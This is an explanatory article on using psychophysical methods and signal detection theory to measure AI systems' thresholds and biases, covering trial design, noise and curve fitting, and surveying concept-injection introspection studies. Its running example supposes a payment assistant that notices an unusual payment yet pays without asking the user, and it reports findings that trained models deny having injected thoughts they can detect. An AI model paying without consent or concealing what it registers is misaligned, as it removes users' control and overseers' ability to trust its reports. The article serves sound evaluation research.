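# Psychophysical methods for measuring the sensitivities and thresholds of AI systems

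## What psychophysics measures and how a model can be its subject

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how an observer's responses change as an experimenter varies a stimulus in controlled steps. Hearing tests and eye charts use its methods. Since 2016, researchers have also applied these methods to artificial neural networks, first to image-recognition systems and later to the language models behind chatbots and AI agents. The model takes the place of the human observer, an image or text is the stimulus, and the model's output is the response.

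Most tests of language models instead give the model a fixed set of prompts and report one pass rate. Suppose an assistant makes payments for a user and may ask for confirmation first. Its developer tests it on 200 payment requests that a careful clerk would have checked with the user, and it asks for confirmation on 160. That 80% pass rate could come from an assistant that asks about every payment above $200 and none below, or from one that asks about four payments in five, whatever the amount. The pass rate also doesn't show why the assistant failed to ask about the other 40. It may not have recognized that a payment was unusual, or it may have recognized this and paid anyway. A developer would fix the first fault by improving how the assistant reads requests, and the second by making it readier to ask.

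Real models show the same ambiguity. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool when the situation warrants it. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64 in balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on cases that warrant a call and cases that do not. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models told the cases apart about equally well, so on this benchmark Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often.

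### Thresholds, slopes, sensitivity and criterion

A hearing test illustrates the basic terms of psychophysics. A tester plays tones at several loudness levels, each many times and in random order, and a listener presses a button on hearing a tone. Each tone and the response to it make up a trial, and the tone's loudness is the stimulus level. The tester then plots the share of tones the listener reported at each level. The resulting curve is a psychometric function, which gives the probability of a response at each stimulus level.

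The curve is usually S-shaped. People almost never press the button for very faint tones and almost always press it for loud ones. For a given tone in between, they press on some trials and not on others. Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023), in *Psychophysics*, attribute this shape to noise in the senses, without which the curve would be a single step. The curve may level off below 100% because people blink or lose focus. They also sometimes hit the wrong button, as the University of Minnesota textbook chapter *Psychometric Functions* notes. The lapse rate is the rate of such misses on very strong stimuli, and the guess rate is the response rate when there is no stimulus.

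The threshold is the stimulus level at which the response reaches a stated probability. Experimenters often use 50%, but some use 80%, so a threshold means little without its percentage. Hexley and colleagues describe the 50% level as an arbitrary convention. The slope is how steeply the curve rises around the threshold. Two payment assistants might both have a 50% threshold of $200 for asking the user before they pay. If the first has a steep curve, its user can predict that it will pay $150 and ask about $250. If the second has a shallow curve, it will sometimes ask about a $60 payment and sometimes make a $600 payment without asking.

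A threshold is useful in practice because it is expressed in the units of the stimulus. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with the average reward that researchers usually report for game-playing agents. Someone who needs an agent to make out objects down to a certain size can compare that size with the agent's measured acuity, but can't tell from its average reward whether it meets the requirement. The paper also points out that a flat curve is informative, because it shows that the property being varied has no effect on performance.

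So far, every button press has counted as evidence of hearing. But some listeners press at the faintest suspicion of a tone, while others wait until they are sure. The eager listener will show a lower threshold even if both hear equally well. To detect this difference, the tester includes catch trials, on which no tone sounds. A press when there was a tone is a hit, and a press in silence is a false alarm. A listener who presses on every trial has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%, so the hits don't show that the listener can hear the tone.

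Sensitivity is how well the responses separate trials with the signal from trials without it. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before giving the positive response, and it measures response bias. Vision scientists also use "sensitivity" for one divided by the threshold. In a task like this one, that number depends on the criterion as well as on how well the responses separate the two kinds of trials.

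A pilot experiment by Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows how much the distinction can matter for a language model. Four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. With each of five prompt versions, every model called at most 16% of the AI-written messages "AI". From those answers alone, all four seem nearly unable to tell the difference. The models also rated their confidence, and Laubrock measured how well the ratings ranked AI messages above human ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6, the largest model, scored between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. Its ratings contained a good deal of information that its answers did not show, because they were heavily biased towards "human". GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest, scored between 0.20 and 0.34, so it ranked the messages backwards. A bias towards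 one answer cannot reverse the ranking, since it shifts the criterion equally for all texts. The two models therefore had different faults, even though their answers were similar.

### Yes/no tasks and forced choice

The hearing test above is a yes/no task, in which each trial contains a tone or silence and the listener reports whether there was a tone. In a forced-choice task, each trial has two intervals and the listener must pick the one that contained the tone, so they cannot answer "yes" to everything. Guessing gives 50% correct, so the curve starts at 50%, whereas a yes/no curve can start at zero. Hexley and colleagues consider forced choice free of response bias if the experimenter randomises which interval contains the tone, and say that experimenters often prefer it for that reason.

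An observer in a two-interval task can still favour the first interval or the second. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study in which each trial paired a human answer with an AI answer, measures this bias by computing a criterion, which it treats as the tendency to select one position over the other. Randomising the order keeps the bias from being mistaken for skill, though a strong bias still lowers accuracy.

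With language models, the yes/no format can introduce another bias, a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, then reworded the question so that "No" meant "use it". Four of the models had looked reluctant to use the tool mainly because they preferred the word "No". The other twelve were reluctant under both wordings.

The choice of task depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Showing the payment assistant two requests and asking which one needs confirmation tests whether it can tell them apart. In use, though, the assistant sees one request at a time and must decide whether to ask for confirmation. A yes/no task tests that decision and preserves the response bias, which is often what experimenters need to measure to predict how a deployed system will behave.

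### From Fechner to neural networks

The German scientist Gustav Fechner formalized psychophysics in an 1860 book that aimed to relate physical quantities to sensations. He built on Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a constant fraction of its starting level. For example, someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 will need about 220 to notice a difference from 200. Fechner inferred that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. In a 1966 book, David Green and John Swets set out signal detection theory, which models the observer as comparing noisy evidence with a criterion. This lets researchers estimate sensitivity and bias separately. The theory has since been applied to medical diagnosis, eyewitness identification and people's trust in automated systems.

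The first proposals to use this toolkit on artificial networks came between 2016 and 2019. *PsyPhy* (2016) offered an evaluation framework for visual recognition, and some of the same researchers extended the approach to face recognition in 2018, as *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) recounts. Psychlab put game-playing agents in a simulated psychology laboratory. *Artificial mental phenomena* (Liang and Acuna, 2019) applied forced choice to language, using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Each stimulus combined an occupation such as "electrician" with a blend of a male and a female term, and the system had to answer "male" or "female". An unbiased system should give each answer half the time when the blend is even. If the answers split evenly at a different blend, the distance between that blend and the even one measures the bias.

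### What takes the place of sensory noise

A language model's responses also vary from trial to trial. Some of this variation comes from random sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Other variation comes from the wording of the prompt. For example, a model may treat "send $200 to Anna" and "please transfer $200 to Anna" differently. Items at the same stimulus level, here $200, can also differ in other ways, such as whether the money is for rent or gift cards.

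Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from generating different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from sampling a particular set of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces prediction noise but not data noise. A developer who runs one $200 request fifty times therefore learns how the assistant handles that request, but needs to test a range of $200 requests to learn how it handles them in general. Repeats are still useful, because Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise in comparisons of two models on the same questions.

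At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so a prompt gets nearly the same answer each time. The answers can still differ because servers process requests in batches. The batch size varies with the load, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which an open Qwen model received the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With code that kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

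This residual variation is small for a one-word answer, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that it matters less for short answers and for probabilities close to 0 or 1. Experimenters should expect to see it near a threshold, where the probability of "yes" is close to one half. Changing the wording has a larger effect. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Altering the input raised these figures to 57% and 27%.

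With sampling switched off, each wording of the payment request has its own amount above which the assistant switches from paying to asking. Suppose ten wordings switch at amounts spread evenly from $110 to $290. Their pooled results trace a smooth curve that crosses 50% at about $200, although no single wording gives a mixed result. The threshold then describes a population of prompts, so a different set of wordings could give a different threshold for the same model. A shallow slope means that the wordings switch at widely different amounts, whereas in a human listener it would suggest noise in the person's hearing.

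Experimenters cannot always turn sampling off. Of the 205 models in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 offered no control over temperature, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. Claude Opus 5 rejects the temperature setting, so *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) had to use the provider's default. Some services accept the setting but ignore it, which is worse because the experimenter gets no warning. With such models, experimenters can only repeat each prompt and estimate the variation.

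### How a model differs from a human subject

Human subjects learn, tire and anticipate. Hexley and colleagues describe listeners who get used to a slowly changing stimulus, or predict when it will become noticeable and respond early. A language model can start each trial in a new conversation, so earlier trials don't affect it, but this advantage is lost when several trials share a conversation. Trials on a model also take little compute and can run in parallel. Experiments on people typically use a handful of volunteers, while Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, collected 168,000 trials from three small models on a single graphics card.

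Experimenters can inspect a model's inner workings more directly than a person's. In signal detection theory, the observer's evidence is hidden, and the analyst infers it from responses. Cacioli could read the evidence directly by using the probability a model assigned to its own answer. An experimenter with access to the probability of "yes" may need one run where a human study needs fifty, at least if the model answers at once. If it reasons first, the probability depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six open models, in versions before and after the training that turns them into assistants. For statements with negations, the classifiers could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several untuned versions did not reflect the difference. Such classifiers can help determine whether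 a system missed something or registered it without responding. But this kind of access is shrinking for commercial systems. Microsoft's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), lists token probabilities and temperature among the features its service does not support for reasoning models.

One serious disadvantage of using a language model as a subject is that its training data may include the stimuli or a textbook account of the procedure, whereas an experimenter can recruit people who know nothing of the experiment. To guard against this, Laubrock used chat messages that students had written for the study and never published, and articles from a local newspaper that apparently did not exist in digital form. A related worry is that results from agents that learn a task by trial and error may partly reflect habits acquired in training. Leibo and colleagues compare these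 agents to laboratory monkeys, which may train for months on a task that a person can learn from a sentence of instruction.

Fechner wanted to measure sensation, but his methods record responses, so they work just as well on a system that has no sensations. Cacioli calls the mapping from human observer to language model "functional, not literal". "Observer", "evidence" and "noise" name parts of the analysis. A threshold of $200 for the payment assistant describes when it asks for confirmation, without any assumption about whether it experiences anything when it does.

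## Choosing what to vary and building the trials

Suppose the payment assistant's developer wants to know how large a payment must be before the assistant asks the user to confirm it. The developer gives the assistant requests to send between $10 and $100,000 and records, on each trial, whether it asks before paying. The amount is the stimulus level, and asking is the positive response. The developer still has to decide how to space the amounts, what else each request should contain and how many requests to write, because these decisions determine what the resulting threshold means.

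### Kinds of scale

An extra $100 doesn't have the same effect at every amount. An assistant may well treat $200 differently from $100, but it is unlikely to treat $50,100 differently from $50,000. The developer can therefore space the amounts by a roughly constant ratio ($10, $30, $100, $300 and so on), as Weber's law suggests for the human senses. Nine levels then cover the range from $10 to $100,000, which would take about a thousand steps of $100.

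The usual curves are suitable only if the response becomes more likely as the level rises. To check this, the developer can run a pilot at widely spaced amounts and plot the share of confirmations at each one, with error bars, before fitting anything. A dip larger than the error bars needs an explanation. For example, the assistant may ask for confirmation of most $30,000 payments but refuse many $100,000 payments outright. The share of confirmations would then fall at the top of the range even though the assistant had become more cautious. Counting every trial on which it did not pay straight away would remove the dip. Plotting each kind of payment separately also helps, since a rise for rent and a fall for gift cards could average out to a flat line.

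Many properties that matter in AI testing have no natural unit, and one substitute is a score computed by a rule. For example, a developer might give a payment request one point for a new recipient, one for an unfamiliar country and one for a demand to hurry. Anyone can recompute the score, but the points may not add equal risk. The developer can check this by comparing requests that reach the same total in different ways. If the assistant asks about 80% of payments whose only point is for a new recipient but 20% of those whose only point is for a demand to hurry, the two points are not equivalent, and the developer should vary the two facts separately.

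Some researchers grade the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human. Working time has a unit, but two hours of data entry may be easier for a model than a ten-minute puzzle. Success should fall steadily as working time increases, both within each type of task and across the whole set. Severity levels ranked by judges give only an order, so the gap between levels 2 and 3 may be much larger than the gap between 3 and 4, and the slope of a curve drawn over ranks has no fixed meaning. If the trend in the model's responses reverses between two levels, a second group of judges can help show whether the ranking was wrong or the model really responds that way.

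Experimenters can also vary something inside the model instead of the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded these numbers while Claude models processed the request "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words. The result is a vector that represents the concept of bread. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer while the model processed and answered this question. In this task, called concept injection, the stimulus level is the strength, which is the number the experimenter multiplies the vector by before adding it.

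Equal steps in injection strength can disturb a model by different amounts. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found that raw concept vectors in the open model Gemma-3-27B grew about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41. They therefore expressed strength as a fraction of the length of the activation they were changing. This makes the size of the change comparable across layers, but not its effect on behaviour. Equal steps can also have unequal effects within a single layer. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, asked a small Llama model which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. At layer 3 it was right 83% of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, but 73% of the time for 2 and 6. Both pairs differ by 4, and under Weber's law the second should have been easier because its ratio is larger.

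Responses to injection don't rise steadily with strength either. Gemma-3-27B usually missed injections at a relative strength of 0.1 and did best at 0.2. Injections of 0.4 or more could break the format of its answers. At 0.4 it also described the injected concept as a visible object on 51% of trials, although the image was plain gray. A single S-shaped curve can't describe this pattern, so an experimenter would have to fit only the rising part or fit a separate curve to each kind of response.

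### Changing the level and nothing else

Real requests for $100,000 tend to have longer invoices and more formal wording than real requests for $10, and their recipients are more often companies. If these features change along with the amount, the developer can't tell which of them the assistant responds to. A template solves most of this problem by keeping every word the same except the number. The number's format can still mislead the developer, because $1,000 has one more digit than $900 and usually a comma. Writing some amounts in words would show whether a jump in the assistant's responses between $900 and $1,000 depends on the format.

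To test whether the assistant responds to one fact, the developer can use a matched pair of requests that differ only in that fact. For example, both requests ask for $2,000 to pay the same plumber's invoice, in the same words, but the account number matches the one the user has on file in one request and differs by two digits in the other. An assistant that asks about both equally often is not using the account number, even if its overall record looks careful. Injection studies can keep even the text of the two trials identical. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the injected token, or "none" if there was no injection, and the text contained no clue to the answer.

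An experiment that varies the text in a prompt should include a control text of the same length. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model various background documents before asking about an injection. When the question was vague, the average of the model's success rates on trials with and without an injection was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler, the highest of any document. The filler was as long as a document explaining how a model might detect an injection. Without the filler, the researchers could have credited the explanation for a gain that extra text of any kind produced. When the question described the injection accurately, the explanation helped and the filler had little effect.

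The same experiment shows why one wording is not enough. Across 24 combinations of question and document, accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38% under the accurate question. The payment developer should write many paraphrases and use each one at every amount, so that a difference between paraphrases isn't mistaken for a difference between amounts. The developer should also report the spread across paraphrases with the average.

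Each trial should start in a new conversation, because an assistant that has just seen the user approve $30,000 may send the next $3,000 without asking. The developer also needs to turn off any memory that carries over between conversations. If real users make many payments in one conversation, the influence of earlier payments is worth measuring in a separate experiment that randomises their order.

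When a model chooses between labelled options, the labels can affect its choice as much as the stimulus does. In the ten-token task, LLaMA-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" on 70% of trials without an injection when the labels ran from 0 to 9 in order, but on 13% when Zou and colleagues shuffled the digits. A developer who offers the assistant "A: pay now" and "B: ask the user" should run each request with the options in both orders. Hahami and colleagues similarly swapped the strengths between the sentences in their two-sentence task, so that a preference for the first sentence helped on one half of the trial and hurt on the other. Even with counterbalancing, a strong preference can outweigh the effect of the stimulus, so the results for each order are worth reporting separately.

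### Catch trials and failed answers

In the payment test, the catch trials could be payments that the user has approved in advance, which give the assistant no reason to ask. Injection researchers use sham trials, in which they run the whole procedure without changing the activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought on about 40% of injection trials before its training as an assistant and 39% after it. On sham trials, the model reported one 42% of the time before that training and never after it, so only the trained version was detecting the injections.

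Catch trials must resemble the other trials in everything except the signal. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran catch trials, with nothing injected, on InternVL3.5-8B, a model that accepts images. It falsely reported an injected thought on 150 of 151 trials. All 150 false alarms occurred with pictures of objects, and the plain gray image produced none, so an experimenter who had used only that image would have missed the problem. For the same reason, the payment developer should include approved payments of $10,000 as well as $10.

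The number of catch trials limits how low a false-alarm rate an experiment can establish. If there are no false alarms in 30 catch trials, the true rate could still be nearly 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 100 trials, that limit falls to about 3%. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran tens of thousands of injection trials on two large open models but only 30 sham trials on one and 50 on the other. They saw no false alarms, but a few dozen more sham trials would have narrowed the range considerably and added very little work.

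Experimenters also need a rule for answers that they can't score. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that 11.1% of answers on sham trials and 14.4% on intervention trials were unreadable. Discarding them would remove a larger share of the intervention trials and could create or hide a difference between the two conditions. Different rules also make published rates hard to compare. Macar and colleagues count an incoherent answer as a failure to detect, whereas Lederman and Mahowald exclude most such answers before computing detection rates, including at settings where few answers were coherent. In the payment test, a malformed payment order should have its own category in the results.

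### Repeating a prompt or writing a new one

Repeating a request reduces only prediction noise, the variation between answers to the same request, so the developer has to divide the budget between repeats and new requests. With *n* requests at one amount and *m* runs of each, the variance of the estimated rate of asking is

*V* = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*)

Here *B* is the variance between requests in the probability that the assistant asks a question, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same request. Suppose that at $1,000 the assistant asks on half of all trials, and that the probability differs between requests with a standard deviation of 0.3, so *B* is 0.09. For a yes/no response with a rate of one half, the two variances add up to 0.25, so *W* is 0.16. A hundred requests run once each give a standard error of 5 percentage points. Ten requests run ten times each give about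 10 points, and a single request run a hundred times gives about 30.

For a fixed number of trials, using new requests therefore gives a better estimate of an average than repeating old ones. Repeats make sense when a new request costs much more than another run. The most efficient number of runs per request is √[(*W*/*B*) × (cost of a request / cost of a run)]. If writing and checking a request costs as much as 20 runs, this is about six runs per request in this example.

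Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected 150 concepts into Gemma-3-27B, five times each. The model detected and named 32.1% of the injections, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.0% to 39.2%. Roughly 190 independent trials would give an interval that wide, but they ran 750. Most of the uncertainty came from which concepts they had chosen, so more repeats of each concept would hardly have reduced it.

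Only repeated runs can show whether an average of 50% comes from requests that each go either way, or from some that always trigger a question and others that never do. Across the 500 concepts that Macar and colleagues injected into Gemma-3-27B, the average detection rate was 39%, but the rate was 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments". For the payment test, the developer could reasonably run most requests once and a random subset ten or twenty times, then use the subset to estimate *B* and *W* and plan the rest of the experiment.

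Small experiments of either kind give imprecise estimates. From a simulation based on pilot data, Ferrara expected 32 items per condition to give a 95% interval about 1.2 units wide for d', which measures sensitivity in standard deviations. An interval centred on 0.5 would run from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the experiment could not show whether the system had no ability or a useful one.

### The concept injection experiments

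Lindsey injected 50 concepts into several Claude models at a range of layers and strengths. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly on about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own words. Later studies ran similar tasks on open models and reported detection separately from identification.

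| Study and model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Macar and colleagues: Gemma-3-27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues: the same, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
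| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues: Gemma-3-27B with a gray image | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues: Qwen3-VL-8B with a gray image | 61.3% | 4.7% | 0 of 151 |

Most of these rates come from the layers and strengths that worked best, so they overstate how well the models do in general. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose the setting for Gemma-3-27B using 50 concepts, of which it detected and named 38%. With the same setting, it detected and named 33% of 100 concepts not used to choose it. The rates also depend on how readily a model reports a thought. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations that drives refusals, detection rose about sixfold. They suggest that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what they can detect.

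An injection might also push the model towards "yes" whatever the question. Hahami and colleagues found this in Llama-3.1-8B. After correcting for its usual preference for "no", the model seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97% accuracy. But the same injections moved its answers just as far towards "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.999), so the yes/no answers contained no evidence of detection. When the researchers instead asked which of ten sentences had received the injection, the same model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, which a general push towards "yes" can't explain.

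Larger models pass the simple version of this control. Lindsey found that injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, and Gemma-3-27B answered "yes" to none of 100 false factual questions. Lederman and Mahowald used control questions closer to the real one. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where the two rates differed, it said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections in itself more often than that, so it had some ability to detect them, but a study that used only factual questions as controls would have overstated that ability.

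Another control replaces the concept vector with a random direction of the same length. Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until Lindsey raised their length to the equivalent of strength 8, and even then it detected 9 in 100. Gemma-3-27B detected none of 150. Ferrara argues that a random direction disturbs a model less than a meaningful one of the same length, so these results may reflect the size of the disturbance rather than a response to meaningful content. A fairer comparison uses a random direction strong enough to shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount as the concept vector. Ferrara achieved that match in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which could not distinguish the two. None of the concept injection studies in the table matched the disturbance this way, so their random controls don't rule out a response to disturbance in general.

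Researchers still dispute what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to say that word. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and its correct ones often came later. Stopping the injection before the model began to answer barely changed detection, but it made the model mention the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.

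Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) go further in *Can LLMs Introspect?* and question whether the models detect an intervention at all. In the standard design, the only unusual trials are the injection trials, so a model can score well by reporting an injection whenever it notices anything odd. The researchers added a third condition in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often labelled these trials as injections too. When the researchers added text manipulation as an answer option, Llama still mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened.

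Other experiments suggest that some information about the concept does reach the model's predictions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into an earlier part of the conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it. The model then chose from a list, which they shuffled five times to remove any effect of order. Under the most favourable prompt, predictions read from a late layer identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a concept more probable without the model recognising it as injected.

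Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested that explanation by asking Gemma-3-27B, under the same injection, for the first word that came to mind. It named the concept on 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. The injection's push towards the word is therefore too weak to explain the model's correct answers, unless mentioning injected thoughts also makes it more likely to say an odd word. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, naming the concept on 3.3% of trials when asked about thoughts and 8.7% when asked for any word. There is thus fairly good evidence that several large models detect a disturbance, but strong evidence of recognising the specific concept for only some.

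Ferrara found no detection in eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. Their reports distinguished interventions from shams with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the interventions did not represent any concept, so this does not contradict the results for larger models. Two checks make the null result informative. First, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report interventions classified all 100 interventions and all 100 shams correctly, so the test could detect the ability where it existed. Second, a simple classifier reading the untrained model's activations identified interventions with 96% accuracy, so the activations contained the information needed to report them. The untrained model always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham. If the payment assistant never asks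 about altered account numbers, the developer can likewise check whether its activations distinguish the altered numbers and whether an assistant trained to ask about them passes the test.

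## Fitting the response curve and reading off a threshold

Suppose the payment assistant's developer has run 40 trials at each of five amounts, using a different request each time, and counted how often the assistant asked for confirmation. The last column of the table gives the values of a curve fitted to these counts.

| Amount | Asked, out of 40 | Share | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
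| $100 | 7 | 17.5% | 18% |
| $1,000 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 33 | 82.5% | 82% |
| $100,000 | 38 | 95% | 95% |

The counts alone suggest a 50% threshold of about $1,000. To estimate the amount at which the assistant asks 80% or 90% of the time, the developer has to interpolate between the tested amounts. A fitted curve does this using all 200 trials.

### The four-parameter function

The usual form of the psychometric function, which Wichmann and Hill set out in 2001, is

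ψ(*x*) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is the stimulus level, in this case the base-10 logarithm of the amount, and ψ(*x*) is the probability that the assistant asks. *F* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, with location α and slope β. The guess rate γ raises the bottom of the curve and the lapse rate λ lowers the top, so ψ runs from γ to 1 − λ.

*Modeling Psychophysical Data in R* (Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the guess rate as one divided by the number of options in a forced-choice task and zero in a yes/no task. The payment assistant might ask about some payments no matter how small they are, so the developer should use the catch trials to check whether its guess rate is really zero.

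Guesses and lapses also make the word "threshold" ambiguous. At the midpoint of *F*, the response rate is (1 + γ − λ)/2. This is 50% if γ and λ are both zero, 75% in a two-option forced-choice task without lapses, and 45% in a yes/no task with a 10% lapse rate and no guesses. A report should say whether its threshold is the midpoint of *F* or the level at which the model responds half the time.

Two common choices for *F* are the logistic and the Weibull:

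Logistic: *F*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*x* − α)))

Weibull: *F*(*s*) = 1 − e^(−(*s*/α)^β)

In the Weibull formula, *s* is the stimulus itself, here in dollars, and α is the amount at which *F* reaches 63%. The logistic is symmetric, so it approaches 100% as gradually as it leaves zero. The Weibull, when plotted against the logarithm of the amount, has a long lower tail and approaches 100% more abruptly than it leaves zero.

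### Fitting the curve to the counts

Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. If the assistant asked on *k* of *n* trials at each level, the fit maximises

log *L* = Σ [*k* ln ψ(*x*) + (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − ψ(*x*))]

with the sum taken over the five levels. For the payment counts, with γ and λ set to zero, the best logistic has its midpoint at $1,000 and a slope of about 1.5 per factor of ten. This slope means that a tenfold larger payment multiplies the odds of asking by about 4.5.

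The developer can then find the amount for any response rate *p* from

*x* = α + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / β

For 80%, the logarithm is ln 4 = 1.39, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.92. The 80% point is therefore 0.92 factors of ten above $1,000, or about $8,400. The same calculation gives a 90% point of about $29,000. A user who wants the assistant to ask at least 90% of the time would get that only for payments of about $29,000 or more, even though the assistant's 50% threshold is $1,000.

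A Weibull fitted to the same counts has its 50% point near $1,500, its 80% point near $12,000 and its 90% point near $30,000. It fits slightly worse, predicting 44% at $1,000, where the assistant asked half the time, but 200 trials aren't enough to rule it out. The choice of curve changes the 50% threshold by half, so the developer should report the thresholds from both curves.

### What an ignored lapse rate does

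A second assistant might change its behaviour more sharply around $1,000 but fail to ask about 10% of even the largest payments. On the same test it might ask 0, 2, 18, 34 and 36 times. A logistic with a 10% lapse rate recovers a midpoint of $1,000 and a slope of 2.9. A plain logistic, which has to rise to 100%, gives a midpoint of $1,800 and a slope of 1.8. It also predicts that the assistant will ask about 99% of $1 million payments, when the real figure is 90%.

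The distortion occurs because likelihood heavily penalises confident errors. A miss where the curve predicts 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, about ten times as much as a miss where it predicts 50%. Flattening the whole curve reduces this penalty, so a few misses on very large payments change its shape around $1,000.

Ordinary logistic regression can't correct for this, because it fixes the ends of the curve at 0 and 1. Balestrucci and colleagues recommend nonlinear or Bayesian fitting when guesses and lapses matter, and warn that a wrong value for either rate biases the other estimates. Five levels are too few to estimate all four parameters well. The developer could add trials at $1 million and $10 million, where any careful assistant would ask, and use the misses at those levels to estimate the lapse rate.

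### Intervals and correlated trials

If all 200 trials of the first assistant were independent, the 95% interval for its 50% threshold would run from about $550 to $1,800. The interval for the 80% point would be wider, from about $3,700 to $18,500, because it also depends on the slope.

Repeated runs of the same request are not independent. Suppose the 40 trials at each amount were instead eight runs of each of five requests. In the earlier example, differences between requests accounted for 0.09 of a total variance of 0.25, so two runs of the same request had a correlation of 0.36. The variance of each observed rate then grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.36, or about 3.5. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. The 40 trials now carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the interval for the 50% threshold widens to between $330 and $3,000. Standard software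 given only the totals will still report the narrower interval.

A bootstrap can account for the correlation. At each amount, the developer draws five requests at random from the five tested, allowing repeats, and then draws eight runs from each chosen request. Refitting the curve to these data gives a new threshold. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the thresholds form the interval. Resampling only individual runs would make the interval too narrow, because it treats the five requests as the only ones that matter. With as few as five requests, even the full bootstrap gives only a rough interval.

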